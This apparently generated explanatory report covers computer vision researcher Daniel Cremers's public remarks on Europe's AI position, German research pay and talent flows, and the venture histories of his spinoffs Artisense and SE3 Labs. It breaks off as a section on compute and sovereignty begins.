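# Daniel Cremers on Europe's competitiveness against US and Chinese AI labs

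## Who Daniel Cremers is and what he has said about Europe's position

Daniel Cremers is a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with interpreting images, and in particular on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes from camera images. He is a director of the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a publicly funded research centre that TUM runs with LMU, Munich's other large university. He has co-founded several companies, including Artisense and SE3 Labs. In interviews since 2022, he has discussed how academic research can compete with the big technology companies and what Germany must do to stay competitive in AI.

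The background to those interviews is a gap that European researchers have complained about for most of a decade. The United States and China have frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, while Europe has good universities but few such companies. People disagree about whether the cause is pay, investment or computing power, and about whether Europe should try to build such models at all.

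### Career

Much of Cremers' research concerns how robots and self-driving cars can work out where they are and what is around them. TUM's *Prof. Dr. Daniel Cremers* lists among his most important publications a 2014 paper on LSD-SLAM, which Cremers wrote with Jakob Engel and Thomas Schöps. SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping. A program starts with neither a map nor the position of the moving camera, and it needs each to work out the other, so it estimates both together and corrects them as new images arrive. LSD-SLAM does this with a single camera. It directly compares the brightness of pixels from one image to the next, whereas many earlier methods first picked out corners and other landmarks and discarded the rest of the image.

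Cremers studied physics and mathematics at Heidelberg and, on a Fulbright grant in 1994 and 1995, in Indiana and New York. After receiving a doctorate in computer science from Mannheim in 2002, he spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one year at Siemens Corporate Research in Princeton. He became a professor in Bonn in 2005 and has held his chair at TUM since 2009. In 2016 he received the Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize, which his chair at TUM describes as the biggest award in German academia. He has also received five grants from the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research. In 2018 he brought the European Conference on Computer Vision to Munich, with 3,300 delegates.

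Cremers's background equips him to answer some questions about Europe better than others. He has led a university group for more than fifteen years, so he knows at first hand what a German chair can offer a young researcher. Prairie Institute's *CREMERS Daniel* also lists him as a start-up co-founder, adviser and business angel (a private investor in very young companies). His knowledge of American industry is more limited and rests on one year, two decades ago, in the Princeton laboratory of a German company. His published biographies include no post at a frontier lab, and his field is some way from the large language models that made those labs well known.

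Cremers also directs the Munich unit of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of research sites across the continent. ELLIS (2020) named him for Munich in its list of units in September 2020. The network grew out of an open letter, ELLIS (2018), in which leading machine learning researchers declared that Europe "is not keeping up". They wrote that many of the best laboratories and the best places to take a doctorate were in North America, and that investment in AI was much larger there and in China. They added that basic research was moving into companies, most of them under American or Chinese control, and that American firms were constantly trying to recruit nearly all of the top people at the few strong European sites.

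As a remedy, they proposed a set of new laboratories, each with around €100 million for infrastructure and a yearly budget rising to €30 million over the first ten years. Oddly, given those sums, they also wrote that there was "no shortage of funding for AI research". They thought Europe lacked posts good enough to attract outstanding scientists, who would then attract others. That view was reasonable in 2018, when a strong university group could still train models close to the best in the world, but it is less so now that the leading models need more computing power than any university has.

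Cremers leads an ELLIS unit and may well agree with the ELLIS letter, but the letter is a collective text and is not evidence of his own opinion, either when it was written or later.

### Interviews and appearances, 2022 to 2026

Most written accounts of Cremers' appearances are a few sentences by MCML, TUM or the broadcaster, naming the subjects he talked about. Only a handful of short quotations give his own words, so it is important to distinguish them from the summaries.

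Cremers gave three interviews in 2022. In August, the Munich daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung* interviewed him and Bernd Bischl, an LMU statistician and fellow director of MCML, for an article titled *Wie Computer denken* ("How computers think"). According to the summary by MCML (2022), they spoke about the future of AI research in Munich and the centre's growing role. Later that month, Fulbright Pulse released the podcast episode *Prof. Dr. Daniel Cremers* (2022), in which Mohamed Kari asked him about his career, his years in the US, Artisense and technology start-ups in general. The show notes contain no quotations from him.

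The third bears most directly on competition with the big American companies. On 26 October, Cremers, Bischl and the third MCML director, Thomas Seidl, were the guests on Industrial AI Podcast's *MCML* (2022), an episode subtitled "Where do we want the core AI/ML research to happen?" For 58 minutes the three talked about research priorities, the role of technology companies and what the hosts called the battle for the best minds. According to MCML's *Industrial AI Podcast* (2022), the hosts also asked what academics should still do in AI and how they deal with competition from Meta, Alphabet or AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Neither the hosts nor MCML attribute a particular answer to Cremers.

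In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the podcast framed the competition as universities against companies, whereas the usual framing now is Europe against America. The two overlap because all three companies in the question are American. But a researcher who leaves a Munich chair for an American company's office across town is lost to the university while remaining in Europe. Keeping researchers in universities and building a European frontier lab are therefore separate goals, and a policy could achieve either one without the other.

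In February 2024 Cremers appeared on the YouTube channel of Josef Griesbauer, a professor at Kempten University of Applied Sciences. MCML's *Daniel Cremers About AI and Machine Learning* (2024) lists philosophical subjects, such as what intelligence is, whether there is free will and what emotions have to do with AI, but not Europe's position. That April he presented MCML's structure and work at the AI Days in Paris, an event of the French research institute PRAIRIE and the start-up association France Digitale.

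His fullest quotations come from that autumn. At the end of October 2024 he gave the keynote at the TUM Talk in Heilbronn, part of a conference on the future of Germany's *Mittelstand*, its small and medium-sized firms. Cremers told the audience of more than 300 that deep neural networks had overtaken humans at recognising images within a few years, both in speed and in catching errors, but conceded that many applications were still not stable enough. "If it's not necessary to complete a task with 100 per cent perfection," he said, "then AI works very well" (TUM, 2024). In the other quotation, he said that scientists and companies alike are driven by the conviction that anything that exists can be improved. TUM published a second English version of that remark with slightly different wording, presumably because he made it in German, so neither version should be treated as his exact words.

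These remarks to business owners are about using AI and don't address who builds it. His advice to start where errors do little harm suggests a practical outlook. The remarks are two years old, and the technology has changed a great deal since, so his comment on reliability is a poor guide to what he thinks of the models of late 2026.

A TUM interview with Cremers in December 2024 covered how AI might improve everyday life. MCML's *Daniel Cremers on AI's Role in Improving Lives* (2024) quotes him as saying, "The goal of AI is to make our lives easier." He hoped above all that it would help with routine tasks. MCML's account mentions reliability, ethics and effects on society, but again does not compare continents.

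In February 2025, Cremers attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, where governments and companies from around the world discussed AI policy. At the summit he met Philippe Baptiste, the French science minister. MCML reported the meeting in *Daniel Cremers at AI Action Summit* (2025) but not what the two discussed. Cremers's public role was in a symposium at the summit's research days, with Stéphane Mallat, Gaël Varoquaux and others, on the mathematical foundations of generative AI and how to scale it up.

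In May 2026, Cremers directly addressed national competitiveness in an interview with the technology channel Everlast AI, which also asked him about the next breakthrough in AI. According to MCML's *Daniel Cremers Featured in Everlast AI* (2026), he expects it to come from world models, which represent an environment and predict how it will change, and not from ChatGPT. Robots and self-driving cars need such models because they have to act in a three-dimensional world. He compared Tesla with Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless taxis. He also said that his team had anticipated the ideas behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, years before DeepMind. MCML writes that he "outlined what Germany must do to stay competitive in the global AI race", but does not say what he proposed.

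LearnOpenCV, a teaching site for computer vision, published a conversation between Cremers and Anna Petrovicheva, the technical head of OpenCV.AI, that touched on cooperation between science and the IT industry. Cremers also sat on a panel with Markus Blume, Bavaria's science minister, at the first Munich AI Day, a conference that MCML organised. According to the press report on idw, a German science news service, Blume said that shaping AI at home is the only route to "technological and economic sovereignty". The report does not quote Cremers.

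### His diagnosis

Reports of Cremers's interviews give only a loose account of how he sees Europe's position. In 2022 he took part in a discussion that treated the big American companies as rivals, competing for people and over where basic research happens. In 2026 he thought that Germany had to do something to remain competitive, and that the technology to watch was one that understands physical space. In his quoted remarks he does not estimate how far behind Europe is, whether in years, money or the quality of models, or explain why falling behind would matter. Some scientists in his position worry about prosperity and others about dependence on foreign suppliers, but there is no record of which concerns him more.

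This evidence is too weak to show that Cremers's concern shifted from universities to the nation. His answers could differ because interviewers asked different questions, even if his opinions stayed the same. Interviewers on an industrial AI podcast asked him about Alphabet, those on a Fulbright podcast asked about Indiana, and those on a technology channel asked about the global race, which had by then been prominent in the news for three years.

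One of the examples he used in 2026 was the contest in self-driving between Tesla and Waymo. Both are American, so the contest he chose had no European entrant, although the field is close to the centre of his own research and important to Germany's largest industry. Another example, AlphaFold, is harder to interpret. If his team did have the main ideas first, that fits an old European complaint that the continent invents things which others then build. However, having an idea early is a long way from making it work on nearly every known protein, and the public source for the claim is his own centre. DeepMind is also based in London. AlphaFold counts as an American success, if it does, because Google owns the laboratory.

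His forecast about world models also deserves some caution. He specializes in 3D vision and expects the next breakthrough to come from it. He may be right, and he is better placed than most to judge, but he also has a stake in the answer. SE3, which he co-founded, raised $30 million in November 2026 to expand a business built on that kind of technology.

### The position in December 2026

The strongest AI models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Europe has few developers of general models, and none of them leads in either group. The best known is Mistral AI in Paris.

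By this measure, the complaint in the 2018 ELLIS letter looks accurate, and its point about control has held up especially well. Google does part of its AI work in London under the DeepMind name, so Europe has people who can build frontier models, but it does not own the companies that employ them.

Munich is still producing academic AI research. Members of MCML had 7 papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2021, 15 in 2022, 31 in 2024 and 54 in 2025, counting workshops. Some of that growth reflects the many researchers the centre added over the same years, and a count of papers is a crude measure of quality. Whatever keeps Europe from being among the leading model builders lies somewhere between publishing research and turning it into products.

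Cremers is not the only one who hopes Europe will do better in the next phase of AI. *Why Europe could still win the next phase of AI*, an opinion piece in the trade publication All About Industries, concedes that the dominant generative AI platforms came from the United States and that Europe was "often a spectator". It then argues, much as Cremers does according to MCML, that AI is moving from text towards systems that understand, simulate and control the physical world. AI may well be moving in that direction, but the claim that Europe could win there needs its own evidence, because the companies that won the first round have the money and computing power to make the same move.

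## Researchers, academic pay and brain drain

The leading AI companies spend heavily on computing power and on researchers, many of whom they recruit from universities. Cremers discussed this competition on the Industrial AI Podcast in 2022, but MCML's summary and the other written accounts of his interviews don't include his views on academic salaries, recruitment by American companies, or how Germany could keep its researchers.

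Other European researchers have argued for years that Europe suffers from brain drain, the lasting departure of trained researchers. Their argument is roughly that Europe trains good people, but American companies offer them more money and computing power than a university can, so they leave. Fewer remain to teach the next students or found companies, which gives those students more reason to leave too.

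The ELLIS open letter of 2018 made much the same diagnosis. Within months, a second group of researchers proposed a network named CLAIRE. In Leiden University's *'Europe loses AI battle'* (2018), CLAIRE's initiator Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning, blamed high salaries and excellent research facilities in the United States and China. Like the ELLIS group, he wanted a first-rate European institute that could keep people.

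ELLIS got its network of units and, in 2023, its first institute, in Tübingen, with €100 million from the Hector foundation. That is much less than the letter asked for. It is unclear whether Cremers signed the letter.

### How German universities set pay

A doctoral researcher in computer science at TUM is usually an employee of the state of Bavaria, with a salary and social insurance. The TV-L, a collective agreement between the trade unions and the German states, sets the salary. Researchers with a master's degree normally start in pay group E13 and move up through its steps as they gain experience. Postdoctoral researchers are on the same scale, usually a few steps higher. Many departments offer doctoral researchers only part-time posts, but computer science departments generally offer full-time ones because they have to compete with industry.

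The university has little room to pay these people more and can't match an offer from Google. It can count earlier work experience when setting their pay, and it can grant up to two pay steps early to recruit or keep someone, which is worth several thousand euros a year.

German universities pay professors on the W scale, which runs from W1 for junior professors to W3 for most full professors with a chair. State law fixes the basic salary, and the university can add bonuses. It negotiates these when it appoints a professor, and again when the professor has an offer from elsewhere. The bonuses have a ceiling, but the university may exceed it to recruit someone from outside the German university system or to stop a professor from leaving that system. Most professors are civil servants, who receive a state pension without paying contributions, so their salaries are somewhat better than they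 look on paper.

The table compares these salaries with American and industry pay. The German figures are approximate and use 2025 rates. The figure for American professors is rougher because pay varies a lot between universities. The engineers' salaries come from *The AI brain drain* (Kiorri, 2026), and the offers to new PhDs come from *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025).

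| Position | Yearly pay before tax |
|---|---|
| Doctoral researcher in Bavaria, full-time, entry step of E13 | about €58,000 |
| Full professor in Bavaria, W3, before bonuses | about €100,000 |
| Full professor of computer science at a leading US university | often $200,000 or more for nine months |
| Senior AI engineer in western or northern Europe | $90,000 to $150,000 |
| Mid-level or senior AI engineer in the US | $140,000 to $210,000, plus bonuses and shares |
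| New AI PhD with a top offer from a US company | high six figures, occasionally seven |

The table's figures for professors are consistent with a comparison in Fortune (2025), in which European associate professors earned half as much as their counterparts at top American institutions, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

A full E13 salary in Germany is better than most of the stipends that American doctoral students mostly live on. The gap opens after the doctorate, when a German university can offer a postdoctoral researcher a slightly higher step on the same scale, usually on a temporary contract. German law generally allows universities to employ researchers on such contracts for up to six years before the doctorate and six years after it, and there are few permanent posts below professor. A researcher who turns down a company's offer at thirty therefore gives up job security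 as well as higher pay.

Paying German professors as much as American ones might help universities recruit from abroad, but it probably wouldn't do much to help them compete with companies, because American universities have the same problem. Sternlicht describes Larry Birnbaum, a computer scientist at Northwestern University near Chicago, trying to recruit a promising researcher whom Google was also courting.

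### Where German graduates go

The most detailed evidence on German graduates comes from *AI Talent Flows in Germany* (Maham, Heumann and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, now called Interface. The think tank published the study in December 2022 and an English edition the following month. Maham and colleagues first looked for leading researchers, defined as people with at least twelve papers at thirteen major AI conferences since 2012, and found 111 in Germany, 16 of them in Munich. They then collected the names of these researchers' doctoral students from university websites, using archived pages from 2015 and 2018 to find former students, and searched for them all on LinkedIn.

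This produced 1,557 names and 898 usable profiles. Of these people, 396 had finished their doctorates, on average three years earlier, and listed a current employer. Of those, 63% were working in Germany, 13% in the United States, 7% in Switzerland, 6% in other EU countries and 5% in the United Kingdom. So most stayed, at least at first, and only about a third of those who left went to the US.

Germany did worse at keeping people who had come from abroad. Among those with a first degree from another country, 46% had left, compared with 31% of those with both degrees from Germany. Maham and colleagues cite a much higher retention rate for the United States, where 82% of the top international AI graduates were still in the country five years after their doctorate.

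But Germany also attracts many researchers from abroad. In the sample, 53% of doctoral students had taken their first degree abroad, compared with about 12% of doctoral students across all subjects in Germany who are international. The team knew the whole path from first degree to current job for 305 people. Of these, 153 had taken their first degree in Germany and 199 were working there after the doctorate. Germany could certainly have kept more of them, but by that count it gained researchers overall, so "drain" is a poor description.

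German universities lose more potential teachers to companies in Germany than to emigration. About 70% of the 249 graduates who stayed in Germany, or roughly 175 people, worked for companies, compared with 147 who had gone abroad to any kind of employer. Only about 75, just under a fifth of the whole sample, were still at a university or research institute in Germany.

Not all 175 should be counted as losses. German universities train many more PhDs than they have posts for, and a doctorate has long been a normal way into German industry. Bosch and Siemens were among the main employers, but Amazon employed the most. Its researchers in Germany count as people the country has kept, although their work belongs to an American firm.

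The team found profiles for only 58% of the names, and people who want an international career may be more likely to have a profile, so the data could overstate emigration. But three years is early, and more people may have left since. Some will also have come back, as Cremers did. A similar survey in 2004, when he was in the US, would have counted him as having left. The team also didn't ask anyone why they had moved, so the study doesn't show how much of the movement was about pay.

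Jakob Engel, a graduate of Cremers' group who wrote the LSD-SLAM paper with him, went on to Meta's research laboratory for virtual and augmented reality, the kind of move that the brain-drain argument describes. This one example is weak evidence of how common such moves are.

### What has changed since 2022

The study's data end before ChatGPT's release and the pay offers of 2025. More recent figures cover far more people but are harder to interpret.

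Kiorri's article, from January 2026, supports both sides. According to one count it cites, Europe has about 30% more AI professionals per head than the United States and nearly three times as many as China, yet it loses more senior people than it gains. The article also quotes figures from the investment firm Atomico showing that Europe's net gain of technology workers fell from around 52,000 in 2022 to 26,000 in 2024. Kiorri presents this as part of the drain. The trend is bad, but Europe was still gaining workers overall, because arrivals from elsewhere more than made up for losses to the US, Canada and Australia.

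A few months later, Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) reported that more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in its data. It used online career profiles up to September 2025 and counted over 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in Germany. More than 3,000 of them were in Munich, more than in any other EU city.

Interface suggests that American policy may be part of the reason, including a new $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. The fee can't explain much of this, since the data end in the month the Trump administration announced it. Earlier cuts to American science funding are a more plausible cause.

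Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported from the same data that the number of AI researchers and engineers in Germany had grown by 65% in a year. That would mean almost 7,000 additional people, most of whom were probably not new arrivals or new graduates. Interface used a language model to sort the profiles into categories, and its classifications matched human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles. A software engineer already in Stuttgart who started working with neural networks, or merely added them to a profile, would have entered the category. This objection applies less to the reversal of flows across the Atlantic, which depends on people changing country and not just on how they describe their jobs.

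Despite the reversal, the US is widening its lead as a destination for highly skilled workers of all kinds, according to the consultancy BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026). Both findings can be true if the US is gaining people mainly from outside Europe.

Senior staff seem to be the weak point. Interface's *Germany's AI Divide* (2026) puts the German AI workforce, on a much broader definition, at about 117,000, the largest in the EU. It reports that the number of people at director level fell by about 6% between 2024 and 2025, and cites earlier work that found net losses to Switzerland, Britain and the US. Emigration is only one possible explanation for the fall, since some of those directors may have retired or lost their jobs.

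Pay may not be the main reason foreign researchers leave, either. Interface also cites a 2025 survey of expatriates that ranked Germany 42nd of 46 countries overall, and last in a category covering housing, bureaucracy, digital services and language. A university can offer a bigger bonus but has little influence over housing in Munich. Career prospects matter too. In a survey reported by Fortune, recruiters said that nearly a third of AI specialists from outside the US go there for opportunities to advance, though the specialists themselves might give other reasons.

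### Who is left to teach and to found companies

The last part of the argument, that departures leave too few people behind, has the least evidence. Germany has been adding professors. According to the OECD, the federal government reached its goal of funding 150 AI professorships ahead of its 2025 deadline. Bavaria has put €5.5 billion into a programme that includes 1,000 new professorships, many of them in AI.

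TUM hired two of its new professors, Stefanie Jegelka and Suvrit Sra, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Humboldt Professorships, an award for bringing leading researchers to Germany. Each is worth up to five million euros, according to India Education Diary's *Technical University of Munich Welcomes Two New Humboldt Professorships in Artificial Intelligence*. Most of such an award pays for a research group, so it makes up for some of what a W3 salary lacks. TUM hired them before Donald Trump returned to office, which suggests that a good enough offer could attract people even when American universities were not in trouble.

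*Germany Urged to Poach US Researchers Unhappy with Trump* (2025) reported that eight economists urged the German government in April 2025 to go further and fund up to 100 professorships for academics based in the US. They wanted Germany to take advantage of the funding cuts and threats to academic freedom there. Their proposal covered all subjects and doesn't show how many American AI researchers wanted to come.

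New posts are less useful if the best candidates don't apply for them. The essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model, built on nearly seven million papers, in which young, highly cited researchers were more likely to move to industry than ten-year veterans with average citation counts. These are the people universities would most like to appoint as professors in a few years. The essay also warns that universities would lose research driven by curiosity instead of profit, along with independent criticism of the companies. But it doubts that individual stars are worth what companies pay them, because teams do most of the important work. If so, a university that loses one famous researcher but keeps a good group has lost less than the industry salary suggests.

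Interface gives two incompatible figures for the number of AI professionals in German education, about 11,000 and about 27,000, so its regional figures are more informative. In Bavaria 14% of AI professionals work in education, compared with 18% in North Rhine-Westphalia. Interface thinks the difference could be due to the strong industrial and IT employers in the south. Munich's universities may therefore have to compete for staff with BMW and Siemens as much as with employers in California.

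There is little sign that Germany lacks founders. The number of German AI start-ups grew by 36% in 2025, and Interface counted 588 AI companies in Bavaria, most of them young. Some researchers who leave universities for industry may later start companies. Others do so directly from research, as Lukas Koestler and Simon Klenk of Cremers' group did when they founded SE3 with him.

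## Artisense and SE3 Labs: venture capital for university spinoffs

Cremers has founded two companies, Artisense and SE3, on research from his group at TUM. He started Artisense in 2016 with the entrepreneur Andrej Kulikov, and a Japanese competitor later bought it. Both companies raised venture capital. A start-up usually raises a small seed round first, then a larger Series A once it has a working product or some customers. A common complaint about Europe is that founders can raise a seed round but not a Series A, so they sell their companies or move to America.

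There is no record of whether Cremers agrees. The written accounts of his interviews include no comments from him on venture capital in Europe or the US, and no general advice on founding a company from a German university. Both subjects may well have come up, since the Fulbright podcast covered start-ups and his LearnOpenCV interview was part of a series called AI for Entrepreneurs.

His published remarks on his companies are about technology. When Artisense announced its seed round, he said that self-driving vehicles of all types would need dynamic 3D maps. TUM's *How autonomous systems learn to understand their environment* (July 2026) quoted him describing a technology that could "truly understand the three-dimensional world". He became chief scientific officer of both companies, kept his chair at TUM and left the chief executive role to a co-founder.

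### Artisense

Artisense built a product on the direct approach to SLAM that Cremers' group had used in LSD-SLAM. The software needed only an ordinary camera and ran in real time, so a car or delivery robot could navigate without relying on GPS. Vehicles could also exchange maps, according to *Artisense*, an account by Project A, one of the company's investors.

Tech.eu (2018) reported Artisense's seed round in April 2018, about two years after the company's founding. Munich Startup's *4.1 million euros for Munich-based deeptech startup Artisense* lists the investors as Vito Ventures in Munich, Project A in Berlin and Chris Hitchen, an Australian entrepreneur living in Munich. Artisense planned to spend the money on improving its software, finding partners in the car and robotics industries, and expanding its offices in Munich, Palo Alto and Tokyo.

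Bridge Report's *Kudan Term ended March 2021* (2021), an analyst's report on the eventual buyer, describes Artisense as a parent company in Silicon Valley with a German company that did research with TUM and the European car industry, and a Japanese one that looked for business in Asia. The report doesn't explain why the parent was in California. Artisense presumably wanted to be near American investors and developers of self-driving cars, although all the investors it named were in Germany. At one point it had 40 employees and had mapped parts of Munich, San Francisco and Tokyo, according to Technologist's *A new way of mapping*.

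The buyer was Kudan, a Tokyo-listed company with its own SLAM software. It agreed in January 2020 to take over Artisense in stages and bought 12% that month. In July it paid €3.9 million for another 26%, according to its announcement *第２回クロージングの完了による Artisense社のグループ会社化のお知らせ* (2020). That price implies a value of €15 million for the whole company.

Kudan bought the remaining 62% in December 2021, a year ahead of schedule. The price was 1.79 billion yen according to Bridge Report's *Kudan second quarter of term ending March 2022* (2022), or 1.7 billion according to Kudan's *Financial report presentation video and its transcript are available online* (2021). This was roughly €13 million to €14 million at the time. Kudan paid most or all of it in new shares. If the first 12% cost about as much per share as the next 26%, Kudan paid a little under €20 million in total.

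Artisense doesn't seem to have raised a Series A. In a release by Kudan in early 2020, Kulikov said that working with a listed company would give Artisense access to capital markets and make its finances more stable. That fits the complaint about a lack of later funding. But the investors presented the sale as a success, and Project A (2020) announced that its exit had gone "as planned". Investors would probably say the same about a disappointing sale, so it is unclear whether Artisense tried and failed to raise more money in Europe.

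Artisense's dependence on its customers' product launches may have been a bigger problem. It had projects with Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and Renault, and Kudan (2021) also listed the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier, the Chinese car-technology firm ECARX and the Hungarian car supplier NNG. Kudan's executives explained that customers first evaluate the software and adapt it to a product, and that substantial licence income starts only when they sell that product. In November 2021 almost all of the group's projects were still in the first phase.

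The pandemic and a delay to a new product had already kept Artisense's 2020 sales below plan. Kudan wrote off everything it had invested in Artisense and lent to it by March 2021. After completing the purchase, it also wrote off all the goodwill, the part of the price above the value of Artisense's identifiable assets, at a cost of another 1,472 million yen, according to Kudan's *営業外収益・営業外費用・特別損失の計上に関するお知らせ* (2022). Kudan described the write-offs as cautious accounting and said Artisense's long-term value had not changed.

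Artisense no longer exists as a separate business. Kudan (2024) reported that it had merged Artisense's technology and organisation into the group by March 2023 and had since renamed the German company Kudan Germany. Kudan runs its European business from there and keeps its research base in Bristol.

Kudan is still losing money. Its sales more than doubled to 1,196 million yen, roughly $8 million, in the year to March 2026, but it made an operating loss of 585 million yen, according to Bridge Report's *Kudan the Fiscal Year ended March 2026* (2026). Its share price fell from 4,020 yen in November 2021 to 1,679 yen in June 2026, so any Kudan shares that Artisense's sellers kept have lost more than half their value.

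### SE3

Lukas Koestler had the idea for SE3 while working for Tesla in the United States, he told Lunden (2026), in *SE3 Labs unveils its spatial AI tools for defence*. He wanted to return to Europe and build a company that solved a hard problem. He turned to Cremers, who had taught him, and to Simon Klenk, another of Cremers' students. Koestler and Cremers had first met at a climbing gym, according to TUM. SE3 was founded in 2023, according to *Se3 Labs*, a page by Seedcamp, one of its investors. The company is named after the mathematical framework for describing the position and orientation of a rigid object in three-dimensional space.

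SE3's software lets a drone work out where it is when an enemy jams GPS. The drone estimates its movement from cameras and motion sensors, then corrects the errors that build up by matching camera images against a map. The software also merges video and sensor data from several drones and ground vehicles into one 3D map and labels the objects in it. Soldiers can ask questions about the map and command the drones in ordinary language, for example by asking for a route that the enemy can't see.

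Conventional vision algorithms, rather than the language model, interpret the terrain. Koestler explained in *SE3, a German startup building 'spatial intelligence' for military drones* (Kahn, 2026) that these algorithms first reduce the sensor data to a database. The model then searches the database and calls other programs, such as a route planner. Giving the model the raw data, he said, "wouldn't work at all". The system can run offline, and customers can choose the language model and require human approval for certain actions, such as take-off.

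The first job is close to what Artisense's software did, and Artisense already counted drones among its markets. Koestler called this part "very robust" and said SE3 had delivered it thousands of times. He thought the command system needed another one or two years of development.

SE3 disclosed €5.5 million in seed funding in June 2026. The main backers were Lakestar, a European venture firm, and Seedcamp from London. Tech.eu also lists the American firm Sequoia's Scout Fund, the founders of Flixbus, and a fund of UnternehmerTUM, TUM's centre for start-ups. In November SE3 raised a $30 million Series A, about €27 million. Accel, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led the round, and Keen, Lakestar and Seedcamp took part.

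The company plans to grow from about 40 employees to 120 and to open offices in London, Berlin, Poland, and the Nordic and Baltic countries. It serves European NATO members and their allies, and has contracts in Ukraine and with the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. Koestler expects defence to bring in most of the revenue for at least another year, while a small team explores civilian robotics.

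### TUM's support for founders

UnternehmerTUM offers founders advice and training for each stage of starting a company, and invests through its own venture capital fund. The TUM Venture Labs give teams access to laboratories, equipment and people who know the market in twelve technology fields. Both have helped SE3. By TUM's count, researchers, students and graduates start more than 100 companies a year, and the two organisations support more than 1,000 teams.

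These figures include many companies that will stay small or fail. TUM also counts its unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion. The 24th was RobCo, a robotics company that three former TUM robotics students had founded six years earlier, according to MCML's *News* of October 2026. So a Munich spinoff can grow well beyond a Series A, though the number of unicorns doesn't show how much TUM's support contributed.

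Artisense had access to less of this support. TUM started the Venture Labs in 2020, the year Kudan began buying Artisense. UnternehmerTUM was well established by then, but it is unclear whether it helped the company.

### Comparing the two

| | Artisense | SE3 |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2016 | 2023 |
| Seed round | €4.1 million, April 2018 | €5.5 million, disclosed June 2026 |
| Origin of seed investors | Germany | Mostly Europe, some US |
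| Next step | Sale to Kudan in stages from January 2020, for a little under €20 million | Series A of about €27 million, November 2026 |
| Source of that money | Japanese competitor | US lead investor, with European firms |
| Known early customers | Car, rail and industrial companies | Bundeswehr, customers in Ukraine |

Prices in Germany rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2026, so the two seed rounds were worth nearly the same after inflation. Both came largely from Europe. Early money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle in either period, at least for a TUM professor with a Leibniz Prize.

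It is harder to say which company raised money faster. SE3 appears to have gone from seed to Series A in five months, but it had avoided publicity until June 2026 and probably received the seed money some time before. It may also have needed less outside money at first. Hirebase's *SE3 Labs builds Spatial AI by combining 3D computer vision* puts first-year revenue in the mid-six figures, though a job advertisement is weak evidence.

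SE3's Series A was larger than the price paid for all of Artisense, and an American firm, Accel, led it. This gives some support to the view that European start-ups still need American money for bigger rounds. But SE3's European investors may have been able to fund the round without Accel, and founders often choose a well-known American firm for its contacts and reputation. The round also shows that European start-ups can raise American money without moving to the US.

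SE3's round was big by European standards but not exceptional. GTAI's *Munich Space and Defense Start-Up Lands Major VC Deal* called a €37 million Series A for the satellite company constellr one of Europe's largest ever, although GTAI exists to promote Germany to investors. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *Agon raises $30mn to build Europe’s synthetic battlefield for defence AI*, that Agon, another European defence start-up, had raised $30 million in its seed round.

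The gap in total funding is much wider. In 2025, American AI companies raised roughly $160 billion in venture funding and European ones less than $20 billion, according to Crunchbase. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was more than twice the European total. Most of the largest rounds went to companies that train frontier models, which SE3 doesn't do, so the gap for companies like SE3 is smaller than these totals suggest. But even without the few largest rounds, American companies raised several times as much as European ones.

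Military customers probably made SE3 more attractive to investors. The Bundeswehr is paying it to develop the command system before the product is finished, whereas Artisense had to wait for its customers to bring their own products to market. SE3 says it has shipped thousands of systems in two years, according to *Munich’s SE3 raises $30M to give Europe’s drones spatial intelligence* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also reports that European armed forces increasingly want independent software that works with different manufacturers’ equipment, which is what SE3 sells. The value of its contracts is not public, so it is unclear how much of its income comes from the German state.

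Selling to armed forces also has drawbacks. German export law limits whom SE3 can sell to, and some researchers don't want to do military work. The company depends on defence budgets staying high. It plans to explore civilian robotics, which would reduce this dependence, but it would then have to deal with slow commercial customers, as Artisense did.

Public money alone can't explain the difference, because Artisense took part in ERASMO, a large European research project on autonomous driving. Such a project pays for research but doesn't commit anyone to buying the result. In the years between the two companies, war also broke out in Ukraine, where both sides jam GPS, and language models became good enough to take spoken orders. Investors also became much keener on AI. In *Wir sehen einen KI-Superzyklus* (Heidenfelder, 2026), two managers at KfW Capital, the venture arm of Germany's state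 development bank, spoke of an AI "supercycle". Artisense might have raised a Series A under those conditions, even without a military customer.

Two companies with the same famous co-founder are also a poor sample of German spinoffs. Most founders have neither his reputation nor his contacts, and the comparison leaves out researchers who never found an investor. SE3 is only about three years old. At that age, Artisense had good investors, large corporate customers and offices on three continents, and was about to be sold.

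## Compute, sovereignty and where Europe could compete

SE3 could start with €5.5 million because it doesn't train large general-purpose models. For companies that do, the biggest expense is usually compute, the processing power needed to train and use AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. European governments are paying for such data centres partly for AI sovereignty, the ability of a country or region to build, run and control the AI it depends on without the consent of another state or a foreign company.

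There is no record of Cremers' views on compute, public funding or sovereignty, or of the proposals for Germany that he made to Everlast AI. His centre receives public money. According to MCML, the 2022 *Süddeutsche* article was partly about the millions of euros that the federal government was putting into the centre. He therefore has a professional interest in research funding, but it is unclear whether he also wants the state to pay for data centres.

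### Five parts of sovereignty

A region can control some of the AI it uses and depend on others for the rest, so it helps to consider chips, data centres, models, applications and ownership separately.

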